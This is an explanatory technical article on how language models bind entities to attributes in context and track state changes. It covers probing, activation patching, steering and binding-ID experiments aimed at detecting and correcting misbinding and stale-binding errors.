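# Detecting and correcting state-tracking errors in language models by reading and editing their binding representations

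## What are binding and state tracking, and what counts as an error?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. When the text mentions several people, files or boxes, the right continuation often depends on which attribute belongs to which entity. A binding is an association between an entity and an attribute that the text establishes. State tracking means keeping bindings correct as the text reports changes to them. For example, a coding assistant has to keep the contents of two configuration files apart and use the new version of a file after an edit.

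A model cannot have learned these associations in training, because they are new in every text. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that binding must therefore happen in the activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text, rather than in the weights, which stay fixed after training. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can inspect and change the activations, so researchers have asked whether they can detect a confusion there before the wrong answer appears, and whether editing the activations corrects the answer. Most of the direct evidence so far comes from tests of small models with public weights on artificial texts, and much of it is in recent preprints.

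### One example, two errors

Consider three sentences: "The key is in box A. The coin is in box B. The key in box A is replaced by a ring." If a user now asks what box A contains, the correct answer is "ring".

The answer "coin" is a misbinding, an error in which the model gives one entity the attribute of another. The answer "key" is a stale binding, an error in which the model returns the old value after a later statement has changed it. Both errors can produce the same answer. If the third sentence had swapped the contents of the boxes, "key" would be both the old content of box A and the current content of box B. To tell the errors apart, an experimenter needs texts in which they produce different answers.

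### From text to answer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, that is, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the work of layer ℓ as

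h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h is the vector at each position. Attn is attention, which moves information between positions, and MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately. The MLP receives h′, which is h plus the output of attention. Every layer reads the vector and changes it only by adding to it, so the vector works as a shared channel between layers, called the residual stream.

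In models that generate text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The ring comes after the first mention of box A, so the vector at that mention cannot contain anything about it. Information about the ring has to reach the answer from the third sentence.

At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If "key" has a higher logit than "ring", the stale answer is more probable. The gap between the two highest logits is a simple measure of the model's confidence.

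To find out what a vector contains, researchers train a linear probe on it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define it as

y ~ softmax(Ah + b)

The vector h comes from the model, whose weights stay frozen, and the matrix A and the vector b are the probe's parameters. A researcher runs the model on hundreds of texts with known bindings, records h at one layer and position, and adjusts A and b so that the probe predicts the right object as often as possible. On a new text, the decoded binding is the object to which the probe gives the highest probability.

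Many of the experiments use probes as error detectors, and the usual measure of a detector is AUROC. The detector gives each answer a score, which is higher when it rates an error as more likely. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so when a model is rarely wrong, a detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

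Two further methods change the activations. One, activation patching, needs two texts. Feng and Steinhardt describe running the model on each text, overwriting the activations at one spot in the first run with those from the second, and checking how the answers change. In the box example, the second text might replace the ring with a pen. If overwriting the activations at "ring" with those at "pen" changes the answer for box A to "pen", those activations carry the content of the box. If the answer stays the same, they don't causally affect it.

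Steering changes the residual stream from h to h + αv, where v is a chosen vector and α sets the strength. Once v is chosen, steering needs no second text. A common choice of v is the average difference between activations from two groups of texts, such as texts where the box holds a ring and texts where it holds a key.

### Three places where the error can arise

A wrong answer does not show what went wrong inside the model, and the remedy depends on it.

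The model may never have encoded the correct binding. Either no activation links box A to its content, and a probe does no better than guessing, or an activation links box A to the coin, and the probe returns the wrong object. Low probe confidence could signal a missing link, but a probe can't distinguish a strong link to the wrong object from a correct one. In both cases an edit has no correct content to use, so the information has to come from outside, for instance from processing the relevant sentence again.

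The model may instead have encoded the first sentence correctly and then missed the update. Its activations still tie box A to the key, and it outputs "key". A monitor that compares a probe with the output would not detect this error, since both give the same wrong answer. A probe would have to detect something else, such as a sign at the third sentence that the box's content has changed. An edit could replace "key" with "ring", but here too the word "ring" has to come from something other than the decoded binding.

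The third possibility is the most promising for repair. The model has encoded that the ring is in box A but still answers "key" or "coin". The mismatch between the probe's reading and the output is a warning, and the reading also supplies a target for the edit, so nobody needs to know the correct answer in advance. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) introduced the term "legible failures" for errors of this kind.

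These cases can overlap. A network may keep traces of both the key and the ring for box A, and the answer depends on which one the later layers use.

### Why decodable does not mean used

A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can extract a fact from the activations. But because the probe is trained, it may have learned the task itself from activations that only identify the words in the text.

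Hewitt and Liang built control tasks to measure this. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Because the tags were random, a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

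Recent work uses the same idea. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studies questions that models get wrong even though the right answer can be decoded. A trained probe found the right answer in 27.2 to 30.8 percent of failures, depending on the model, but a control probe with randomised labels flagged 10.0 to 14.9 percent, so the first figure alone overstates the probe's success. The control also has to test for the shortcut that a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed, and activations from early positions in the chain succeed more often than those from late ones. One of the paper's controls therefore gives all activations from the same position the same random label, to detect a probe that has learned only the position.

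To check for bindings more directly, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept all the statements and changed only the question. In the box example, when the question changes from box A to box B, the output of a probe that reads the binding changes from "ring" to "coin", while a probe that detects only which objects occur in the text, or which came last, gives the same output for both.

Even a probe that passes all these checks may be reading something that has no effect on the answer. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found a clear case in CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on code. Given a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", their probes could detect that the jar was gone both at the word "jar" and, somewhat more accurately, at the box number. Erasing this signal at the object made the model name the removed object again, but erasing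 it at the box number did not, so a monitor attached to the box number would have been reading an accurate signal that the model does not use.

Testing whether a model uses a representation requires intervening on it, and interventions need controls because any large enough change to the residual stream can alter an answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore compared their steering vector with a random one of the same length. Barez and colleagues add that a vector may shift several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use. They treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism.

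### Two meanings of "before the error shows"

In the narrow sense, predicting an error means using a probe to read the model's activations after it has processed the whole question but before it outputs the answer token. This leaves enough time to withhold or edit the answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues take their measurements at this point.

In the wide sense, the warning comes several steps earlier, for instance right after the third sentence, before anyone has asked about box A. The difference matters most for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools. If an agent is about to write a wrong file name, a warning in the narrow sense comes at that moment, while one in the wide sense would show ten steps earlier that the agent's record of the files is out of date.

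The wide sense is meaningful only if the model keeps such a record before it needs it, and Tang and colleagues found little sign of one. They used texts about seven boxes and probed the last token of the question. Probes that predicted which box held each object were less than 30 percent accurate on objects the text mentioned, where chance was about 12 percent. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box the question asked about were close to 90 percent accurate, where chance was about 50 percent. Nor could a box's current contents be read from the sentences that changed them. The model seems to gather the relevant facts once it has the question. A failed linear probe does not prove that the information is missing, since the model might store it in a nonlinear form. Still, the result suggests that early warnings are much harder to produce than late ones.

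### Beakers and boxes

Attempts to read entity states from activations go back to *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). The paper studied BART and T5, which encode a whole text and then generate from the encoding. It used two domains, Alchemy, which describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and a series of instructions to pour, drain or mix, and TextWorld, which consists of text adventure games. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on these texts, froze the models' weights, and trained linear probes to recover the state of each entity.

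In Alchemy, the probes got 75.0 percent of the beakers entirely right with BART and 75.5 percent with T5. Assuming that no beaker had changed gave 62.7 percent. In TextWorld, the probes reached 95.2 percent with BART and 96.9 percent with T5. A beaker's state was easiest to read from the words that first described the beaker, even though the instructions came later. This is possible because the encoders of BART and T5 attend in both directions.

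Li and colleagues also edited the encodings directly, using one text in which an instruction empties the first beaker and another in which it empties the second. They copied the second beaker's encoding from the second text into the encoding of the first. The combined encoding, which no real text had produced, should represent both beakers as empty. With T5, 75.4 percent of the instructions generated from it were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two original encodings. Li and colleagues left open whether errors in a model's output come from errors in its internal state.

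In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) questioned the Alchemy figures. In 62.7 percent of the cases the beaker was still in its initial state, and many others ended with an empty beaker, which a single word such as "drain" reveals. Only 12.4 percent of the cases required the model to combine the initial state with later changes. The probe was right on just 3.1 percent of these, despite its high average accuracy.

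Kim and Schuster's test became the standard one. A text describes the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". Kim and Schuster scored the answers by the number of operations that had affected the box, and separated out the cases in which its contents had changed. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial description, so their typical error was a stale binding. Of the models in the main comparison, only GPT-3.5, whose training included a lot of code, consistently beat a strong random baseline, and it still got more than a quarter of the boxes right after seven operations. Because the test measures only outputs, its results don't show whether the model missed an update or registered it but failed to use it.

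The models in that comparison are now old, and later work has revised part of its conclusions. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) supported the link between code training and entity tracking in more model families. But *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that much smaller models can track entities when the text is a natural story instead of a list of numbered boxes. Human readers made many mistakes on the same stories.

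## How does a model mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

Finding what links a box to its content requires looking at the model's activations, because tests of its answers only show how often it confuses two boxes. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model marks both members of a pair, such as box A and the key inside it, with the same abstract tag, which they call a binding ID. Later experiments found that this tag mainly encodes the pair's place in the text and becomes unreliable in long lists, where models rely more on other signals.

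### One tag for each pair

The box example begins, "The key is in box A. The coin is in box B." According to the binding ID account, the model handles these two sentences in four steps.

1. It assigns an abstract ID to each pair, 0 to the first and 1 to the second. The ID does not depend on which boxes or objects the text mentions.
2. The activations at each box encode the box and the ID of its pair.
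3. The activations at each object encode the object and the ID of its pair.
4. When a question names box A, the model retrieves the object that has the same ID as box A, and answers "key".

Feng and Steinhardt also made a more specific claim, that the model combines content and ID by simple addition:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Γ_E(e, k) is the activation for entity e in pair k. The content vector f_E(e) depends only on the entity, and the binding vector b_E(k) depends only on the pair. The second line splits attribute activations the same way. Entities and attributes have different binding vectors for the same pair, so later layers have to match b_E(0) with b_A(0) to find the answer.

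Most of the tests used LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion parameters, and short texts about where people live. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name the city where Alice or Bob lives, the model had to retrieve the right country and recall its capital.

One of the account's two predictions is factorizability, which means that an experimenter can replace the activations at an attribute separately, because they contain everything the model uses about that attribute. Feng and Steinhardt tested this with activation patching, replacing the activations at one person's country with those at the country in the same place in another text. They froze the activations at the other names and countries, so the experiment tests how the model uses its activations, not how it builds them. The model then answered as if the text had given that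 person the new country, and its answers about the other person stayed the same. When they replaced the activations at both the name and the country, the model gave the new country when asked about the new name, and assigned roughly equal probabilities to all the countries when asked about the old one.

The other prediction is position independence, meaning that if the model matches IDs, it should not matter where in the text the activations are. LLaMA applies position information separately in every layer, so an experimenter can change an activation's apparent position without changing its content. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two names past each other, and then did the same with the countries. If position alone encoded the binding, a complete swap would have reversed the answers. Moving the names had almost no effect. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country came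 later, regardless of the person in the question. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards later words and correct for it in their accuracy figures.

### Exchanging two bindings by adding vectors

If binding vectors are added to content vectors, an experimenter should be able to swap two bindings by arithmetic. The experimenter can't observe b_E(0) or b_E(1) directly, because every activation also includes content, but can easily estimate the difference between them. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at each entity over 500 samples, then subtracted the first entity's average from the second's. Because the names were random, the content cancelled out, leaving an estimate of b_E(1) − b_E(0).

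In the box example, the activation at box A is f_E(box A) + b_E(0). Adding b_E(1) − b_E(0) turns it into f_E(box A) + b_E(1). Subtracting the same difference at box B gives f_E(box B) + b_E(0). Box A now has the same ID as the coin, and box B has the same ID as the key. When asked about box A, the model should answer "coin", even though the text hasn't changed. In general, adding b_E(k′) − b_E(k) moves an entity from pair k to pair k′.

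The same exchange also works at the objects. Making both exchanges at once should cancel them out, since box A and the key then both have ID 1. The table gives LLaMA-30b's accuracy on the texts about people and countries, counting an answer as correct if it matches the original text.

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
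| Exchange the IDs of the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange the IDs of the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Exchange both, with random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is especially good evidence for the account because two edits that merely damaged the activations would not restore the correct answers. Such damage could explain only the low accuracy in the second and third rows.

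The exchange also affects further reasoning. In a harder version of the task, the question listed which colour the resident of each city likes and asked for one person's favourite colour. LLaMA-65b's accuracy on the two people was 0.73 and 0.79. It fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 after either exchange alone, and recovered to 0.71 and 0.77 after both.

Binding vectors from one kind of text often work in another. Feng and Steinhardt removed the binding information from texts with three people and three countries, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33). They then added binding vectors estimated from other texts. Vectors from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88, those from sentences about favourite foods gave 0.80, and those from sentences about coloured shapes gave 0.71. Vectors from short biographies, in which the attribute was a whole description, gave only 0.47. Random vectors gave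 0.31. The exchange worked in both model families they tested, LLaMA and Pythia, and more reliably in larger models.

The differences used in an exchange could still contain traces of particular names. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a similar experiment that changes the ID at the entity named in the question. To guard against such traces, it estimates the vectors on half of the entities and tests them on the other half.

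Feng and Steinhardt found evidence that a misbinding can arise when binding vectors are too close together. They replaced the binding vectors of two pairs with vectors of their own choosing and varied the distance between them. When the vectors were far apart, the model answered correctly, even with combinations it would not normally produce. When they were close together, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which is chance with two pairs.

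One exception to this account is a multiple-choice task on which Tulu, a 13-billion-parameter model, linked each option directly to its letter. The experimenters used two texts with the same options in the same order but with the letters exchanged. When they copied only the activations at the end of each option from one text to the other, the model chose a different letter. If the model had relied on binding IDs, its choice would not have changed, because the options and their positions were identical in both texts. A monitor that reads binding IDs would therefore miss some bindings.

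### The tag encodes order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, asked what the tag represents. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents, followed by an unfinished sentence about one of the boxes, such as "Box Z contains the". They recorded the activations at the box's name in that sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. In the middle layers, most clearly in layer 8, the boxes lined up along the first of these directions in the order the text introduced them.

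To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues changed the activation x at the first box to

x* = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

where B projects x onto the ordering directions, v is the size of one step, β is the number of steps and α scales the edit. One text put coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, followed by a coat, a string, a watch and some meat in four more boxes. Without an edit, the right answer for box Z is "coffee". With one to six steps, the model answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". The edit moved the answer down the list, but it repeated the map and skipped the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list corresponds to a range of values, so a fixed step can stay within a range or jump over one. Averaged over 1,000 texts, three steps most often produced the object three places further on. The results were similar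 for five other relations, such as selling and pushing, and in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

This is consistent with position independence, because order in the list and word position differ. Dai and colleagues put filler words in front of the list, which moved every box to a later position without changing the order. The value along the ordering direction was almost uncorrelated with the amount of filler and strongly correlated with the order. The model seems to record a box's place in the list when it reads the list, and this record seems to stay with the activation when an experimenter changes the activation's apparent position.

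In another control, Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that they no longer said which object was in which box, for example by stating that a bell and a box "are scattered around". The boxes and objects still had matching values along the ordering direction, with only a slightly weaker correlation. The direction therefore mostly encodes order, such as that box A and the key both came first, and a probe that uses it to monitor bindings could report one that the text never stated.

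Dai and colleagues also found the ordering direction in Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code, and report that edits had about twice the effect there as in Llama2-7B. They suggest this could partly explain why code training improves entity tracking. But they scaled the edit by 5 in Float-7B and by 3 in Llama2-7B, so the comparison is weak.

### Three signals in long lists

When a list has two or three entity-attribute pairs, a tag for each pair's position explains a model's answers well. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 pairs and found that models combine three ways of retrieving the answer.

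The positional mechanism finds the queried entity's place in the list and retrieves the attribute at the same place. This is another name for the ordering tag. The lexical mechanism uses the queried entity's identity to retrieve the attribute that the text pairs with it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem that arises because the model reads left to right. Suppose the text is "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?" "Tim" comes before "tea", so the activations at "Tim" cannot contain the information that he loves tea, and the lexical mechanism has nothing to match. However, the activations at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim", which the model fetches and follows when the question mentions tea.

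To separate the three mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of texts in which each mechanism leads to a different answer:

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They copied the residual stream at the last token of the second text into the run on the original text. If the copied vector encodes the second place in the list, the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it encodes a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the model still answers "tea", the copied vector had no effect.

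With 20 groups of entities, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Many of the remaining answers came from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and most of the others clustered around the position that the positional signal indicated. Of those two mechanisms, models relied mainly on the reflexive one when the answer came first in its group and on the lexical one when it came last.

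The positional signal seems to blur because the model does not represent the middle places distinctly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained probes to read an entity's place in the list from its activations. The first and last places were easy to separate, but the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups. To test whether text length was the cause, they padded shorter lists with filler to the length of a list of 20. The pattern still depended mainly on the number of groups.

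The pattern appeared in all nine models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The ten tasks included boxes, musicians and their instruments, and Python dictionaries. All nine models did two of these tasks, but only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten, so the evidence that the pattern holds across all ten tasks comes from two fairly small models.

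Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula that predicts the score Y_i of the candidate answer in group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

The indices i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional signal also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The curve's width σ depends on the place in the list. The 1{…} terms equal 1 for a single group and 0 for all others, so the lexical and reflexive signals each affect the score of only one group. The weights w and the width σ come from fitting the formula to data.

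The data came from 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices. On held-out combinations, the formula matched Gemma-2-2B's average answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper's "95% agreement" refers to this similarity between probability distributions after an intervention, not to the share of a model's mistakes that the formula predicts. A sharp positional signal alone reached 0.44, less than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. Using all three signals, but with the positional one sharp instead of blurred, gave 0.85, so the blur is an important part of the explanation.

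Other work suggests that the mixture depends on how a model is built and trained. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compared text-only models with models also trained on images, using texts with up to eight objects. The text-only models relied mainly on position, while the models trained on images matched the content of the words, which should work for lists of any length. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) studied how a transformer's method of encoding word positions affects the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones combined. A monitor tuned to the positional signal in one model might therefore work poorly in another.

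A single tag per entity may also be too simple for ordinary text, where a file can have an owner, a size and a date. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) argues that models arrange such facts in a kind of grid, with one cell for each combination of entity and relation.

### Which misbindings to expect

In ordinary text, all three signals indicate the same answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with one of the other two, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer those two signals shared. Misbinding becomes likely when the lexical and reflexive signals are weak and the positional signal is blurred. The account therefore predicts that errors will be most common in the middle of long lists, and that the wrong answer will usually belong to a nearby entity. In a list of 20 boxes, a model asked about box 10 should name the content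 of box 9 or 11 more often than that of box 2.

Long stretches of text between the pairs should make such errors more likely. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse. The positional information almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

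These predictions come from interventions, and the evidence from natural errors is mixed. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, examined the mistakes of seven models. An entity's place in the list predicted whether the model would make a mistake, with an AUROC between 0.593 and 0.843. Adding a measure of how much the activations at different entities overlapped improved the AUROC by at most 0.0048. Both results support the positional account, but when a model was wrong, its answer came from a neighbouring entity no more often than chance.

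This is not necessarily a refutation. Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 tokens of unrelated text between the list and the question, and their models' accuracy was highest for the first entities and did not recover at the end of the list. They also tested only the positional signal, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues need all three signals to predict which answer a model gives. Still, natural misbindings may not usually be confusions between neighbouring entities.

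### How many bindings a model can hold

Ravulapalli and Chadha mainly wanted to measure how many bindings a model can recall before its accuracy collapses. They listed entities with one assigned task each, in the form "entity: task", and then asked the model for one entity's task. They increased the number of bindings until a model's accuracy fell halfway from its accuracy on a single binding to chance.

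Among 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, this number grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.82, so doubling a model's size multiplied its capacity by about 1.8. The exponent is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.25. The models come from only four families, and the researchers found the relationship after looking at the data.

A coarser test of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters gave capacities from 3 to 24 bindings, where 24 was the most the test could measure. Capacity did not rise consistently with size. Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters held between 3 and 6 bindings, while Qwen2.5 held 3 at 0.5 billion parameters, at least 24 at 3 billion, and 16 at 7 billion. The median was 3 for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. Among the smaller models, this difference was no longer detectable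 once the researchers controlled for size, but only three of those models were new. The two tests also gave different results for GPT-2, which held three bindings in one but could not reliably recall even a single binding in the other. The capacities are therefore specific to the test, and they don't show how many bindings the far larger models that companies now deploy can hold.

Even with a single binding to remember, 256 tokens of unrelated text lowered recall accuracy by a median of 0.137, and by 0.538 in the worst case. With eight bindings, the median accuracy of eight models fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

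Accuracy on single questions can also be misleading when a task needs several bindings at once. Suppose a model recalls each of ten file settings correctly 95 percent of the time. It gets all ten right in 95 percent of runs if its errors all occur in the same runs, but in only 50 percent if no two errors occur in the same run.

None of this shows whether the model has lost a binding or just failed to retrieve it. Ravulapalli and Chadha express the problem as

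p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

where p is accuracy, b is chance, s is the probability that the model still holds the value, and a is the probability that it retrieves a value it holds. A model that holds every value but retrieves half of them has the same accuracy as one that holds half and retrieves them all. Only the second model has actually lost information. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at the activations.

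### Where a monitor should look

Where to look for an entity's attribute depends on word order. In a list such as "Box A: key", the box comes before its content. Since tokens cannot attend to later ones, changing "key" to "coin" leaves the activations at "Box A" unchanged, so they cannot contain the box's content. Ravulapalli and Chadha confirmed this with probes on four models. At the entity's token, the probes identified the entity perfectly, but their accuracy on its assigned task was between 0.017 and 0.054, where chance was 0.040.

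The entity's token can still carry a tag that the model later attaches to the value as well. In "Alice lives in the capital city of France", for example, the model tags Alice with a binding ID before the text mentions France. A probe's failure to find the value at such a token therefore does not show that the binding is missing.

In "The key is in box A", the object comes first, so the activations at "box A" could encode the key, but not the ring that later replaces it. The experiments on binding IDs, ordering and capacity all used bindings that never changed, so they do not show how a model tags the ring. Research on circuits for changed bindings addresses that question.

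A monitor that works before anyone asks a question would have to separate the tags from everything else in the activations, then compare the tags at the boxes with those at the objects. Later work attempts the separation with a method based on second derivatives (the Hessian). Comparing raw activations would be misleading, because in seven of the eight models for which Ravulapalli and Chadha had the data, an entity's place in the list accounted for at least 98 percent of the variation between the activations at entity tokens. Even a monitor that read the tags accurately would not detect that the model had mistakenly given box A the coin's tag, because the model's answer would match the tags.

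The value becomes much easier to read once there is a question. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes then identified the assigned task with an accuracy between 0.51 and 0.86 in five models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues traced how the information reaches the last token in Gemma-2-2B. In layers 11 to 16, they stopped the last token from attending to the entity named in the question, and accuracy dropped from 98 to 37 percent. When they also blocked attention to the token after the entity, accuracy dropped to 8 percent. So the information the model needs reaches the last token mainly through the entity in the question.

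In layers 16 to 18, the last token of Gemma-2-2B contains the signals that point to the answer, and the answer itself appears there only in later layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by copying the last token's activations from a second text, whose answer was "cod", into the model's run on the original text, which did not contain that word. Activations copied just before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to, but activations copied one layer later did. A probe trained to recognise objects may therefore find nothing in the earlier layer, even though the model has already selected which object to retrieve. To warn at that stage, a monitor has to read the place or pointer instead.

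*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) adds a reason to prefer readings taken close to the answer. It finds that models retrieve a binding again from its source when a question requires it, rather than keeping it in a persistent slot. A probe can decode the binding at many points in the text, but the model uses it at only a few, so a correct early reading does not guarantee that the model will retrieve the same value later.

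## How can a binding be read out of a model's activations?

If a model marks a box and its content with matching tags, software that compares the tags could list the model's bindings before anyone asks a question. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced propositional probes, which do this for short texts about two people. If a text says that Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, the probes extract the statements LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). The extracted statements are often correct even when someone has manipulated the model into answering wrongly. Later work extended the approach to texts with several facts about each person. Two more general tools recovered bindings poorly in experiments.

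### Finding the words, then pairing them

Training a separate probe for every possible statement would be impractical. Feng and colleagues used 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which already allow 4,260 statements about where someone lives, what they like to eat or what work they do. The researchers therefore used simple probes to detect the words and a separate measure to determine which words belong together.

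Each of the simple probes, called domain probes, covers one category, such as countries. It takes the activation Z at a single token and computes

P(Z) = the value i with the largest uᵢ · Z, if that product is above h, and otherwise "none"

Here uᵢ is a vector for one country and h is a threshold. To get the vector for Laos, Feng and colleagues averaged activations that represent Laos and subtracted the average over all the countries. They used layer 20 of the model's 40 and the last token of each word, because an analysis of the model's gradients located most of the information about a word there.

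A lookup algorithm then combines the results.

1. Run the name probe on every token, and keep the tokens where it detects a name.
2. Run the country probe on every token, and keep the tokens where it detects a country.
3. For each country, calculate its binding similarity to every name, and pair it with the name that scores highest.
4. Do the same for foods and occupations.

The category of the attribute determines the relation, so a country always produces a statement about where someone lives. The algorithm pairs every attribute it detects with some name, even if the text doesn't connect the attribute to anyone. It can also assign both countries to the same person.

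### Measuring whether two tokens are bound

The lookup needs a measure that responds to binding and ignores content. Feng and Steinhardt, who split activations into content and binding vectors, could estimate only the differences between binding vectors, not how the binding vector of a name relates to that of its attribute. Feng and colleagues assumed that there is a matrix H for which

b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′)

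is large only when k = k′, that is, when the entity and the attribute belong to the same pair. They also assumed that H ignores content vectors, so that it works on whole activations.

Feng and colleagues calculated H from how the model's answers respond to small changes in its activations. An H fitted to examples with known bindings would cover only the kinds of binding vectors in those examples. The calculation used texts with two names and two countries and had four steps.

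1. **Erase the binding.** They estimated the difference between the two names' binding vectors, Δ_E = b_E(1) − b_E(0), then added half of it to the first name's activation and subtracted half from the second's. Both names then have the same binding vector, halfway between the original two. They did the same with the countries.
2. **Perturb the activations.** They added a vector x to the first name and subtracted it from the second. They added another vector y to the first country and subtracted it from the second.
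3. **Measure the binding strength.** They asked the model where each person lives and averaged the probabilities of the two correct answers. This average is F(x, y). Without a perturbation, the model can only guess, so F(0, 0) = 0.5.
4. **Differentiate.** They calculated the mixed second derivative, H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF(x, y), which is also called a Hessian.

The derivative must be mixed because changing only the names doesn't restore the binding. The two countries would still have the same binding vector, so the model would still choose between them at chance. F changes only if x and y both change, in directions that the model matches with each other. For small perturbations, F is therefore roughly 0.5 + xᵀHy, and differentiating once with respect to x and once with respect to y leaves H.

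In the model that Feng and colleagues used, H has 5,120 rows and columns. Singular value decomposition, which writes H as USVᵀ, ranks its directions by how strongly they affect F. Feng and colleagues kept the top 50 and defined the binding similarity of two tokens s and t as

d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z_t

with activations from layer 15. The formula uses U, which describes the binding vectors of names, for attributes as well. Feng and colleagues suggest that a name and its attribute have the same binding vector around layer 15, and that the attribute's vector then changes before the model uses it around layer 30. They treat the success of the probes as the real justification for this choice.

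### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the first for binding and the second for content. The activation for Alice is (1, 3), for Bob (−1, 1), for Laos (1, 1) and for Peru (−1, 2).

Averaged over many texts, the difference between the second and first binding vectors is (−2, 0) for both names and countries. Adding half of it to Alice and subtracting half from Bob gives (0, 3) and (0, 1). Laos and Peru become (0, 1) and (0, 2). All the first coordinates are now zero, so the binding is gone.

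Suppose also that this toy model scores a name and a country by multiplying their first coordinates, and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. After the perturbation, Alice's first coordinate is x₁, that of Laos is y₁ and that of Peru is −y₁. Alice's score is x₁y₁ with Laos and −x₁y₁ with Peru, so the probability of the correct answer is

F(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x₁y₁))

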